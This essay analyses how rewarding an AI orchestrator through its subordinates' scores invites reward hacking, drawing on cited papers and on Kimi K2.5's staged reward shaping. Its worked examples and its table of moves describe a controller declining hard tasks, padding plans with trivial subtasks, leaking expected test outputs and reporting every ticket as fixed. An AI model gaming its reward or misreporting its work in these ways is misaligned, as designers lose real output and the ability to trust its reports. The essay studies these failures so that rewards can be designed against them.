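# Rewarding an AI controller for the performance of its subordinate systems

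## What a controller rewarded through its subordinates is

A controller is an AI system that does little of the work itself. It splits a job into parts, assigns them to other systems, sets limits on time and computing power, and combines the results. Controllers are called "orchestrators" or "manager agents" in papers on language models. The systems that carry out the assignments are the controller's subordinates. The designer is the person or group that sets the controller's reward and whose goals it should serve. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, so delegating involves more than calling a subroutine.

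This arrangement is already common in software. *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (Holloran, 2026) describes a controller that has done most of the maintenance on one developer's code since June. Five times a day, it reads the open issues and proposed changes in nine repositories and hands each task to a subordinate. Matos (2026) built a controller, described in *Symphonika*, that picks up issues from the code-hosting site GitHub and runs coding agents on them in separate workspaces.

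Training a controller, rather than just instructing it, requires deciding what to reward. The obvious choice is to reward it when its subordinates do well, but the first difficulty is defining "do well" in terms a computer can calculate.

### The set-up and a running example

Suppose a controller distributes software tickets (requests to fix a fault or add a feature) among three coding agents. It reads the queue, decides which agent gets each ticket and how much computing power the agent may use, and reports to the designer at the end. Each agent's score is the share of its tickets for which the new code passes a set of automatic tests.

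In symbols, the controller takes an action a, which here is the whole plan of assignments and budgets. The n subordinates produce work with scores m₁ to mₙ, their measured performance. The controller then receives

R = f(m₁, …, mₙ) − c

where f is a rule for combining the scores, such as taking their average, and c is a cost, such as the bill for computing power. The designer cares about something else, the true value V of the work. V is missing from the formula because nobody can read it off when the reward falls due. It depends on whether the repaired program still works next year, and on whether the next programmer can understand it.

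*E³-Orch* (2026) trains a real controller on a reward much like this one. The reward rises with task performance and with the completeness of the controller's plans (whether they are well formed and executable), and it falls with the resources used in execution. The subordinates' parameters are frozen while the controller trains, so the subordinates are a fixed part of its environment. The ticket example makes the same assumption.

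Suppose nine tickets are waiting: six easy ones worth 1 each to the designer and three hard ones worth 5 each. Any of the three agents solves an easy ticket every time and a hard one half the time. Assume that the tests are perfect, that f is the average and that there is no charge for computing power. If each agent gets two easy tickets and one hard one, its expected score is 2.5/3, or about 0.83, and the expected value of the work is 6 + 3 × ½ × 5 = 13.5. If the controller leaves the hard tickets in the queue, every agent scores 1 and the value drops to 6. The controller's reward rises by a fifth, while the designer loses more than half of the value. A charge for computing power would also favor skipping the hard tickets, since skipped tickets use none.

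### Reinforcement learning, reward hacking and the principal-agent relation

In reinforcement learning, a system follows a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions given what it has observed. The system acts and receives a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more probable. The system does not need to understand the reward or want it. An "incentive" here is therefore only a kind of behaviour that the reward would reinforce if the controller tried it, whether or not the controller has it as a goal. Controllers also tend to receive their reward late. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the controller either delegates a task or submits a final answer at each round, and the final reward comes only after several subordinates have finished jobs that often take dozens of steps each.

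Reward hacking is raising the reward in ways that do not raise true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. When all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and a controller can learn nothing from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs do exist within a finite set of policies. A designer therefore cannot find an f that is safe against every conceivable controller, but may find one that is safe against the policies that training is likely to reach.

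The scores that go into f are also proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys their usual sources: models of human preference, AI judges, and programmed checks such as unit tests. Each reduces what people want to a single number, and models have learned to exploit all of them, in ways ranging from padding an answer to rewriting the tests. A controller's reward inherits every such fault in the scores and also misses whatever f leaves out.

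Economists have studied this kind of problem for longer. In a principal-agent relation, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose actions or knowledge the principal cannot fully observe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. A rich find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing from working hard, so the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a rich find makes the effort worthwhile and raises the expected profit to about $1,433.

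The bonus works because it rewards what the owner wants, which is gold. The controller, in contrast, is rewarded on a measure that is not its principal's objective. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts built on such a measure do not, in general, produce the best behaviour, even when the agent is indifferent to risk.

A controller draws no wage and cannot quit, and there is no particular reason to think it dislikes effort, so the part of the theory about motivating reluctant people to work has little relevance. Baker's part needs only an agent whose behaviour shifts toward whatever raises the measure, and reinforcement learning is designed to produce such shifts. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which applies the economics to AI, also assumes only that a system behaves as if it were maximising some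 mixture of the score and the designer's goal.

### Two gaps between the reward and the designer's goal

Scores differ from value. The closest formal match to the controller's situation comes from Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, who model a manager whose only job is to divide a fixed resource. The manager puts a share a into one line of work and 1 − a into another. Each unit adds v₁ or v₂ to true output and p₁ or p₂ to measured output, and the manager privately knows these figures when choosing. Pay is a salary plus b₁ per unit of measured output on the first line and b₂ on the second. The manager also has a favourite split, α, and bears a personal cost of (h/2)(a − α)² for departing from it. Setting the derivative of the manager's payoff to zero gives

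a = α + (b₁p₁ − b₂p₂)/h

The split depends on what moves the measures, not on v₁ or v₂, and it serves true output only to the extent that p and v rise and fall together. Chaigneau and Sahuguet conclude that a firm should pay little for the badly measured line and hire a manager who happens to care about it. A designer has no labour market from which to choose a controller with the right preferences, so this remedy is harder to apply to AI than the diagnosis is.

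Wang and Huang reach a similar result for AI systems. If quality has more aspects than the evaluation covers, the uncovered aspects never get more effort than the designer would choose, and ordinarily get less. They assume that the score has some influence on behaviour, so the theorem shows the direction of the distortion, but its size has to be measured. Their second result, which is more relevant to teams, concerns systems with many tools. They suppose that each tool adds an aspect of quality, and so does a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools, because the output of one tool feeds another. Three tools make 3 pairs and ten make 45. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of aspects it covers shrinks toward zero. Subordinates that pass work to one another resemble these tools, though in a large team most pairs never interact. A controller that limits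 handovers would also slow the growth in the number of aspects to evaluate.

The other gap is in assigning credit, because a good score may not be the controller's doing. In a week when only easy tickets arrive, the three coding agents score 1 under any assignment, even a random one, and the controller receives the full reward. In a bad week, it may match every ticket to the right agent and the scores may still fall. A single run shows what happened under the chosen plan, but not what would have happened under another. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, points out that this problem gets much worse in long runs. One message warning that a plan will fail can rescue a run of 1,500 steps, but a reward spread evenly over the run gives that message no more weight than routine messages. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection,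 only eight attach a signal to the controller's own decisions, and as of May 2026 Zhang found none that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop.

Closing one gap does not close the other. The controller would still be rewarded for lucky weeks even if the scores measured value perfectly. If its contribution were measured perfectly but the scores were not fixed, it would be rewarded for contributing to the wrong quantity.

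### What a controller can change that an ordinary agent cannot

A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can raise its reward by writing better code or by cheating on the tests, and in both cases it acts on its own work. A controller can affect its reward in more ways because it also determines what there is to score.

The controller chooses which subordinates do the work. Suppose three coding agents score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, for an average of 0.8. If the controller stops using the third agent, and f averages over the agents in use, the average rises to 0.9 even though no agent's code has improved. The controller also chooses the tasks, as in the example of the hard tickets left in the queue. It sets the budgets, so it can make one subordinate look capable and another incapable by giving the first plenty of computing power and the second almost none. Often it also writes the report from which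 the designer learns how the work went.

That last power makes the controller hard to classify in the economists' scheme. Rauba and colleagues treat the supervising system as the principal and worry about what its subordinates hide from it, because each works within its own limited context and the supervisor sees only what they send back. To the designer, the supervisor is also an agent, and it has the same advantage over the designer, because it receives the subordinates' results in its context while the designer may see only a summary.

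The controller's position also rules out a standard remedy. When some tasks are easy to measure and others are not, a firm can often give them to different people and offer strong bonuses only for the easily measured ones. Chaigneau and Sahuguet note that this fails for a manager whose only task is allocation, because there is no other task to separate from it. The same is true of a controller's allocation work, though a designer can still take reporting away from the controller.

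### Three cases

The clearest public example of such a controller is the main agent of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes training it to create subordinates, give them parts of a task and run them in parallel. It can direct up to 100 of them. On broad search tasks, using subordinates raised a standard accuracy measure from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0% and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. The team froze the subordinates, partly because of the credit problem, since whether the final answer is right or wrong does not show which subordinates worked well. The reward combined the final result with two temporary auxiliary terms. It is hard to tell how common such training is elsewhere. Zhang notes that the public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe teams of agents but do not disclose whether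 either company trains the coordination itself.

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, propose a manager agent for teams of people and AI systems. The manager can inspect a task's logs and outputs, add, remove or break up tasks, change the dependencies between them, assign work and send messages. It receives a large reward only when the whole workflow succeeds. A designer can add rewards based on time, cost and overall quality, weighted by the preferences of the person who ordered the work. The manager is also penalized for breaking constraints, heavily so for rules that must always hold. The workers have separate, simpler rewards, such as one for finishing their own tasks well and on time, so they may put those tasks ahead of the project.

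In principle, this reward tracks what the client wants, but that depends on how someone measures success and quality. The proposal's own tests show how much different measures can disagree. Masters and colleagues ran managers based on GPT-5, a model from 2025, on 20 simulated workflows. They gave these managers instructions but did not train them on the reward. A manager that reasoned before each action got about 80% of the tasks in its plan completed, yet its average score for achieving the goals was only 0.31 out of 1. A simpler manager that handed out all the tasks at the start and never intervened scored 0.50, though it kept to the constraints less well. Newer models would surely do better on both counts. But a designer who rewarded the first manager for completed tasks would have rewarded a plan that mostly missed its goals. Since the manager can add and remove tasks, it would also have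 been editing the list used to calculate its reward.

A controller can also set its subordinates' rewards instead of their assignments. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), a language model wrote and revised the reward code for pairs of learning agents, such as two simulated cooks who must pass ingredients across a counter, and the method kept the code whose learners did best at the task. The language model did not learn from the outcome, so this system fits the set-up only in part. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) fits better. Its agents learn to give rewards to other learners, and each is trained to give rewards in a way that raises its own later return, minus a penalty for the amount it gave.

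## Listing what the controller can do and what each move earns it

Before training anything, a designer can find many faults in a controller's reward by listing every move the controller can make and working out how each one affects the reward R and the true value V. The reward is meant to encourage moves that raise both. A move that raises R while V stays flat or falls reveals a fault in the design, which is much easier to correct on paper than after training.

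### Declining the hard tickets

In this version of the software ticket example, the queue holds ten tickets and even the easy ones can fail. The coding agents fix each of the six easy tickets with probability 0.9, and each fix is worth 1 to the designer. They fix each of the four hard tickets with probability 0.4, and each fix is worth 3. The controller's reward is the share of attempted tickets that pass their tests. The tests are accurate and computing power is free. If the agents attempt all ten tickets, they can expect 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4 = 7 passes, a pass rate of 70%. The expected value to the designer is 5.4 from the easy tickets and 4.8 from the hard ones, or 10.2 in all.

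If the controller can decline tickets and declines the four hard ones, the agents pass 5.4 of the remaining six on average. The pass rate rises to 90%, but the value falls to 5.4.

The controller can also drop the hard tickets one at a time. Declining one gives a pass rate of 73% and a value of 9.0, declining two gives 78% and 7.8, and declining three gives 83% and 6.6. Each step raises the controller's reward, which suits a training algorithm that makes small adjustments. Dropping a ticket raises the average whenever that ticket's chance of success is below the average, however valuable the fix would have been. Once the hard tickets are gone, the controller expects the same 90% from attempting six easy tickets as from attempting one. If each attempt carries even a tiny penalty, the best plan is to attempt a single easy ticket and ignore the other nine, for a value of 0.9.

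One repair is to divide passes by the number of tickets that arrived, so that a declined ticket counts as a failure. Attempting everything then earns 70% and declining the hard tickets earns 54%. This works as long as the agents have time for the whole queue. If they have time for only six tickets, choosing six easy ones brings 5.4 passes, a reward of 54% and a value of 5.4. Choosing four hard tickets and two easy ones brings 3.4 passes, a reward of 34% and a value of 6.6. The controller again earns more for the worse choice, because a pass counts the same whether the fix is worth 1 or 3.

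### The full list of moves

The table below applies the original reward, the pass rate on attempted tickets, to the same queue. Without any of these moves, the reward is 70% and the value is 10.2. A designer would replace these illustrative figures with measured ones.

| Move | Use that serves the designer | Use that the reward overpays | Reward and value after the overpaid use |
|---|---|---|---|
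| Accepting or declining tasks | Turning away tickets nobody can fix | Turning away the four hard tickets | 90%, 5.4 |
| Defining subtasks | Splitting a hard ticket into parts the agents can manage | Splitting each easy ticket into three and counting every part | 86%, 10.2 |
| Choosing and dropping subordinates | Giving each ticket to the agent best at it | Where the reward averages over agents: giving two agents one easy ticket each and the third agent all the rest | 82%, 10.2 |
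| Distributing computing power | Spending most where a fix is worth most | Spending a spare allowance on four easy tickets | 73.6%, 10.6 (on the hard tickets: 73.2%, 11.2) |
| Setting the subordinates' rewards | Rewarding fixes that last | Rewarding passed tests alone, so that agents neglect whatever the tests miss | 73%, 8.4 |
| Passing on information | Telling agents what the user needs | Telling agents which outputs the tests expect on the hard tickets | 94%, 5.4 |
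| Reporting results | Flagging failures so that someone can deal with them | Reporting every ticket as fixed | 100%, 10.2 |

Some of these moves raise the average score without improving any code. If an easy ticket consists of three parts that must all work, each part passes about 96.5% of the time, so splitting six easy tickets into eighteen such parts raises the average. In the row on choosing subordinates, two agents score 0.9 on their single tickets while the third scores 0.65 on the other eight. Averaging over agents gives those eight tickets together no more weight than one easy ticket.

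The row on computing power depends on how much each kind of ticket benefits. The figures assume that the spare allowance lifts an easy ticket from 0.9 to 0.99 and a hard one from 0.4 to 0.48, so the easy tickets gain slightly more passes and the hard ones much more value. Real tasks may behave differently. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, ran two language models on 60 checkable tasks of the kind people give a personal assistant. A policy for allocating computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 0.60 to 1.00, at 4.8 times the cost. If hard tickets gained that much, spending on them would raise R and V together, and the fault in this row would vanish. (A controller may also keep computing power that other teams need, which is a matter of what it pays for that power.)

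Setting the subordinates' rewards matters only if the subordinates learn. The figures in that row assume that agents that learn only from passed tests fix 95% of the easy tickets, but that each fix is worth a fifth less because it is harder to maintain. In the row on information, the agents write code that returns the expected outputs, so all four hard tickets pass their tests without being fixed.

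Reporting is the simplest case to analyse. In Su's model, an agent receives a bonus for each success it claims, and some claims go unchecked. For any bonus above zero, the agent maximizes its reward on an unchecked task by reporting success, whatever happened. Making the bonus smaller therefore does not help, and the designer has to check outcomes or take the scores from a source the controller cannot alter.

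The designer's ability to notice a move also matters. Economists distinguish hidden information, which an agent has before it takes the job, from hidden action, which it takes afterwards. Rauba and colleagues apply the distinction to subordinates, and it applies equally well to the controller. If the designer has not read the ticket queue, a controller that has read it can decline hard tickets unnoticed. An independent estimate of each ticket's difficulty and worth, made before the controller opens the queue, would expose this pattern. Leaking test outputs is a hidden action, and a log of the controller's messages would reveal it.

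### Tracing paths from the decision to the reward

A list made by hand can miss things. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a more systematic check, which starts from a causal influence diagram. This drawing has one node for the system's decision, one for the utility the system maximises (here the reward R) and one for every other relevant variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision means that the system observes that variable before it decides. The arrows cannot form a loop.

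In the ticket example, the decision is the controller's plan. The difficulty of the waiting tickets has an arrow to the plan, because the controller reads the queue. The plan has an arrow to the set of tickets attempted, which has arrows to the number attempted and the number of passes. Difficulty also has an arrow to the number of passes. Both numbers have arrows to the reward. True value V has arrows coming in from the set of tickets attempted, the number of passes and the worth of each ticket, but none going out.

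Everitt and colleagues then define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, a system has such an incentive on a variable X if, supposing it could choose how its decision affects X separately from all the decision's other effects, the choice would change its expected utility. In symbols, the condition is that for every optimal policy

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where U is the utility and U_{X_d} is what the utility would be if X took the value that a decision d would give it, while everything else stayed as it is under the policy. The graphical test is much simpler than the definition. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on from X to the utility.

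The number of tickets attempted passes this test because the plan affects it and it affects the reward. Difficulty fails because the plan has no effect on it. If the controller could define its own subtasks, the drawing would need another node for their difficulty, with an arrow from the plan and another to the number of passes, and that node would pass the test. V also fails because nothing leads from it to the reward, so the controller has no incentive to control V or to protect it. The plan still lowers value from 10.2 to 5.4, but this is a side effect, and the definition excludes side effects on purpose.

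The diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible. No set of numbers can produce the incentive if the chain is missing, and even if the chain exists, the real numbers may not be among those that do. Everitt and colleagues note that the diagrams cannot compare the strength of two incentives and that someone must already know the causal structure. They also admit that the diagrams work poorly when causal relations change over time, which is a problem for a controller that creates new subordinates as it runs. The diagram is best used to find variables to add to the table, and the arithmetic then shows whether each one is a problem.

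It can also suggest repairs. In an example from the same paper, a system recommends posts and its utility is the number of clicks. One chain runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by stirring up strong emotions that make the user easier to predict. The proposed repair is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, as long as the predictions are based on the user's opinions before the posts changed them. The system then earns nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for choosing posts the user likes.

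Dividing the number of passes by the number of tickets that arrived is a similar fix, because the number attempted then no longer affects the reward directly. The reward must still depend on the number of passes, or the controller would have nothing to learn from, and this dependence still draws a busy team toward the easy tickets.

### Separating a bad reward from a weak team

Low value can have causes other than a faulty reward. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study settings where several people each delegate to their own machine and the machines' choices affect one another. They separate alignment (whether preferences match) from capability (how well the machines satisfy the preferences they have) and measure each for individuals and for the group.

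In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. The Autobahn earns a car 6, minus 3 if both cars take it. The beachfront road earns a car 2, minus 2 if both take it. Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. The passengers value the trips differently, and get 2 and 3. If the first car had taken the beachfront road, which its passenger prefers, the passengers would have got 4 and 6.

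Individual alignment is the similarity between a machine's preferences and its own principal's, after rescaling to make the two comparable. It runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Individual capability is the fraction of the available payoff that a machine gets, given what the others do. Collective alignment is the similarity of the machines' preferences to those of a hypothetical machine whose preferences depend only on their joint welfare. When each machine pursues its own payoff, the group can end up with a poor outcome. Collective capability is the share of the resulting loss that the machines recover by cooperating.

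Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so success on three is no evidence about the fourth. They also construct games in which every machine has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes its best response, yet the only stable outcome loses almost all the welfare the principals could have had.

Their model gives each principal one machine, so it doesn't cover a single controller over many subordinates. Its distinctions still help diagnose why the ticket team may produce little value. The controller may earn more by declining hard tickets, which is a failure of individual alignment. If it cannot tell which agent suits which ticket, it lacks individual capability. If each coding agent's score covers only its own tickets, an agent may break another's work without lowering its own score, which is a failure of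 collective alignment. Agents with compatible scores may still edit the same file at once because they cannot coordinate, which is a failure of collective capability.

Unlike the other failures, misalignment can do more harm when the controller is more capable. A clumsy controller that hands out all ten tickets produces a value of 10.2, while one skilled enough to maximize its reward produces 5.4. Sourbut and colleagues did not find this effect in their experiments. They generated random games and varied one measure at a time, holding the others at 0.9 in their main example. The principals' welfare rose with every measure, including capability. When alignment is that high, extra capability mostly benefits the principals. The same result may not hold when the controller's reward is less well aligned.

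Sourbut and colleagues also found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Estimating alignment only requires comparing how the machine and its principal rate the same outcomes. Estimating capability requires knowing what the machine could have achieved instead, which the data may never show. For a controller, this suggests taking a sample of finished work, having people assess its true value and checking whether R ranks the results in the same order as V. The sample should include plans the controller does not currently choose, such as attempting every hard ticket.

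### Whether the reward becomes a goal

A serious objection to this analysis is that Everitt and colleagues define incentives through optimal policies, and training does not produce optimal policies. Training strengthens whatever the system was doing when it received a high reward. A controller trained on pass rates might therefore learn to plan carefully without having high pass rates as a goal. In that case, a list of which moves earn reward would be a poor guide to its behavior.

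The objection holds for one meaning of "incentive". When people say that a salesperson has an incentive to oversell, they usually mean that the salesperson knows about the commission and is motivated by it. The table of moves relies only on the weaker meaning used so far, that overselling pays, and anyone who happens to do it will prosper and perhaps be copied.

What survives of the objection is that training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. The starting frequency therefore matters, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how. It covers a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the attempts, and its reward exceeds that average by Ā standard deviations, then each batch of training adds

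Δθ = κη · π · Ā

to the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how readily the model produces it. The factor κη is a constant of the training recipe. The formula borrows its logic from population genetics, where a gene's spread depends on how common it already is and how much advantage it gives.

In the ticket example, luck alone gives the pass rate a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Declining the hard tickets adds 20 points, so while declining is rare, it has a large advantage of about 1.6 standard deviations. If the controller starts by declining them in 1% of attempts, each batch adds only 0.016κη. At 10% of attempts, the addition is about eight times as large, and if the controller never declines them, the addition is zero.

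The team that trained Beam checked predictions of this kind against 318 training runs. How common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning predicted how common it would be afterwards, but some behaviours changed greatly, and adding the reward advantage made the predictions more accurate. The runs concerned a language model's own conduct rather than a controller's allocation of work, but it is still easy to add a column to the table for how often the untrained controller makes each move. Moves that are both common and over-rewarded deserve the most concern.

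If a controller's parameters never change, merely telling it about a bonus may do little, since Su found that wording a prompt around incentives had no detectable effect on verified success. But a designer who tries twenty sets of instructions and keeps the one with the highest pass rate is still selecting for declined tickets, just as training would.

Motives matter again when conditions change. If the designer starts counting declined tickets as failures and tells the controller, a controller that pursues its reward could immediately start attempting them. One that simply has a habit of avoiding hard tickets would keep declining them until further training removed the habit. The original reward was the same for both controllers because, as *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* points out, reward functions generally do not depend on the reasoning behind a behaviour. Which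 reasoning a controller learns may depend on what it happened to try early in training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can measure and test what they have mostly argued about in words. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explores the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, even reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if training is varied enough. This could happen in a controller because a habit of avoiding database tickets is reinforced only when such tickets come up, while a strategy of finding out what the score measures and raising it can be reinforced on every task, whether coding, research or scheduling.

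This argument has a gap, since doing the work well is also a strategy that applies everywhere. Variety favors reward-seeking over honest effort only when some scores are faulty, because a reward-seeker can then earn more than an honest worker. The outcome also depends on whether lessons learned on one kind of task carry over to others, and evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a drift toward pleasing the grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for it in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. It is hard to predict whether a controller trained on many kinds of work will learn a few bad habits or a general strategy of raising the score, so its designer has a reason to correct the rows that give too much reward before training starts.

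## Choosing between final outcomes, subordinates' scores and the controller's plans

A designer can base the controller's reward on the final outcome (whether the repaired program works), on the subordinates' scores along the way (how many tickets passed their tests) or on the controller's plan (whether it divided the work sensibly). The outcome is usually closest to true value, but it comes late and gives the controller little guidance. Rewarding scores or plans gives more guidance, but the controller can then increase its reward without getting more useful work done.

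Many designers combine the three. The reward for Kimi K2.5's controller has one term of each kind.

### The three terms of Kimi K2.5's reward

*Kimi K2.5* gives the reward as

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The term r_perf measures the success and quality of the final answer. The term r_parallel rewards the controller for creating subordinates, which is a feature of its plan. The term r_finish is the rate at which subordinates complete their subtasks, so it is a crude score for the subordinates. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two auxiliary rewards count.

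Each auxiliary reward is meant to prevent a particular failure. A controller trained on r_perf alone can fall into "serial collapse", in which it does all the work itself although it could run subordinates in parallel. This is probably because a controller new to delegation writes poor instructions, so its first attempts score worse than working alone, and training discourages delegation before the controller gets good at it. r_parallel counteracts this by rewarding the controller for launching subordinates, but it can encourage "spurious parallelism", in which the controller launches many subordinates without dividing the work meaningfully. The Kimi team added r_finish to discourage that.

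It is only a partial remedy, because the controller defines the subtasks. A plan full of impossible subtasks scores badly on r_finish, but a controller that asks fifty subordinates to look up today's date would score perfectly. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the model's successor, describes "fake parallelism" as meaningless subtasks created to game the metrics. A completion rate doesn't penalize such subtasks if they are easy.

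The effect of r_parallel also depends on how it measures parallel work. *Kimi K2.5* labels it an "instantiation reward", which suggests that launching subordinates is enough to earn it. Zhang, in the survey of orchestration training, describes it as a reward for real speedup over working in sequence, which would be harder to game because idle subordinates do not make a job finish sooner. The team's own label is probably the better guide. Running more subordinates at once does not always save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models as controllers, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subordinates running at once but did not save more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

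The trained system raised item-level F1 on broad search tasks from 72.8% to 79.0%. This measure combines the share of required items that the answer contains with the share of the answer's items that are correct. The system's speedup on those tasks grew from 3 times to 4.5 times as the required accuracy rose. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, its accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent. On an in-house benchmark built around jobs that suit parallel work, it scored 58.3% and a single agent scored 41.6%.

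These figures compare a team with a single agent, so they do not show how much the auxiliary rewards contributed. Zhang notes that the public material has too little detail on the optimizer, the data and the effect of each component for anyone to reproduce the method. Moonshot AI has kept using the method, which is named in Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for a later version with up to 300 subordinates.

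### How padding can beat a sound plan

The weights on r_parallel and r_finish can determine whether a padded plan earns more than a sound one. Suppose a sound plan scores 0.3 on r_parallel, 0.8 on r_finish and 0.7 on r_perf, while a plan padded with trivial subtasks scores 1, 1 and 0.4. If r_parallel and r_finish each have weight λ and r_perf has weight 1, the sound plan earns 0.7 + 1.1λ and the padded plan earns 0.4 + 2λ. The padded plan earns more when λ exceeds 1/3.

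Setting λ below 1/3 from the start does not solve the problem, because an untrained controller cannot yet produce the sound plan. Suppose it scores 0.5 on r_perf and 0 on the other two terms when it works alone, and 0.4 on r_perf when it makes an honest but clumsy attempt to delegate. If that attempt scores 0.3 on r_parallel and 0.8 on r_finish, it beats working alone once λ exceeds about 0.09. A weight of 0.2 would therefore lift the controller out of serial collapse. But a padded plan that also scores 0.4 on r_perf beats the clumsy attempt at any positive weight, because its auxiliary rewards add up to more. The controller can therefore learn to delegate well only from r_perf.

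The Kimi team therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that the final controller would be optimized for the task itself. Moonshot AI's announcement of *Kimi K2.5* calls this "staged reward shaping", which encourages parallelism early in training and task success later. In the example, the sound plan earns more reward once λ drops below 1/3.

This can still fail if the weights stay high for too long. By the time they fall, the controller may have stopped trying sound plans, so training has none to strengthen. Padding can also survive if it doesn't harm the final answer, because r_perf then doesn't penalize it. Kimi K2.5 separately limits critical steps, the length of the slowest chain of work. Moonshot AI has not disclosed how quickly it reduced the weights, and Zhang found no theory of how to choose such a schedule. Zhang suggests basing the schedule on a measurable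 sign that training is converging instead of on the number of training steps.

### When the final outcome is enough

The Japanese company Sakana AI trained a controller with almost no auxiliary reward. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) describes a small language model, the Conductor, that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker model, gives it instructions and lists the earlier answers it may read. The workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor receives 0 if a program cannot parse its plan, 0.5 if the plan is well formed but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. It gets no extra reward for using workers in parallel or for finished subtasks.

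After 200 rounds of training on 960 problems, the Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. Three of the seven were types of test it had not trained on. It learned to call on planners and checkers although the reward had no term for using them. Sakana AI reports in a web summary with the same title that the Conductor answers simple factual questions in one step and builds larger workflows for harder ones.

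The half point for format is also an auxiliary reward, but a safe one. A plan must be well formed to produce a right answer, so the controller never has to choose between format and correctness. Nobody has to schedule the half point's removal either, because training scores each attempt against others at the same problem, and the half point cancels out once every attempt in the group is well formed.

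The Conductor had an advantage that many controllers lack, which is that its workers were already good at the problems. Nielsen and colleagues credit them with sparing it the usual difficulty small models have in finding successful behaviour to learn from. An outcome reward teaches nothing when every attempt in a group gets the same result. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) calls this "reward collapse" and gives its probability as

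pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts in the group. With eight attempts and a success rate of one half, fewer than 1% of groups are uninformative. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% are. It would take 69 attempts per group to bring that down to a half, and for a controller each attempt means running a whole team.

Rewarding subtasks helps because failed attempts can complete different numbers of them. *Explorer-Zero* shows that if all G attempts fail, the chance of collapse is the sum of q_jᴳ over all j, where q_j is the chance that a failed attempt completes exactly j subtasks. If failed attempts are equally likely to complete none, one, two or three, a group of eight failed attempts collapses about once in 16,000 times. This is the best argument for rewarding intermediate scores. But it depends on completing more subtasks meaning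 getting closer to the goal, and a controller that writes its own subtasks can complete more of them without getting closer.

A designer can also make success more common before reinforcement learning begins. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a controller called ParaManager on a reward that included a bonus for parallel calls. Without preliminary training, it still drifted into answering questions by itself in a single turn, much as in serial collapse. Early on, it rarely produced executable calls, so most attempts failed whatever it tried. Training it first on 4,470 successful runs prevented the collapse. Yuan and colleagues also removed problems that a larger model had solved in all eight attempts or in none, which makes groups more informative but leaves the hardest problems out of training.

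If a designer can reliably check the final result and the controller already succeeds fairly often, the designer has little reason to reward anything besides the outcome. Even then, the controller benefits from every flaw in the check, and it gets credit for having strong subordinates unless the designer subtracts the reward a default decision would have earned.

### Subordinates' scores and the problem of weights

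Zhang sorts the rewards used in training teams of language models into eight families, each with its own weakness.

| Reward family | What it scores | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | The team's final result | Members that contribute little still share the credit |
| Individual | Each agent's own result | Agents concentrate on subtasks they can easily solve |
| Role-specific | How well each agent fills its role | The standards for different roles do not fit together |
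| Process | Each step or turn | Extra steps that add nothing |
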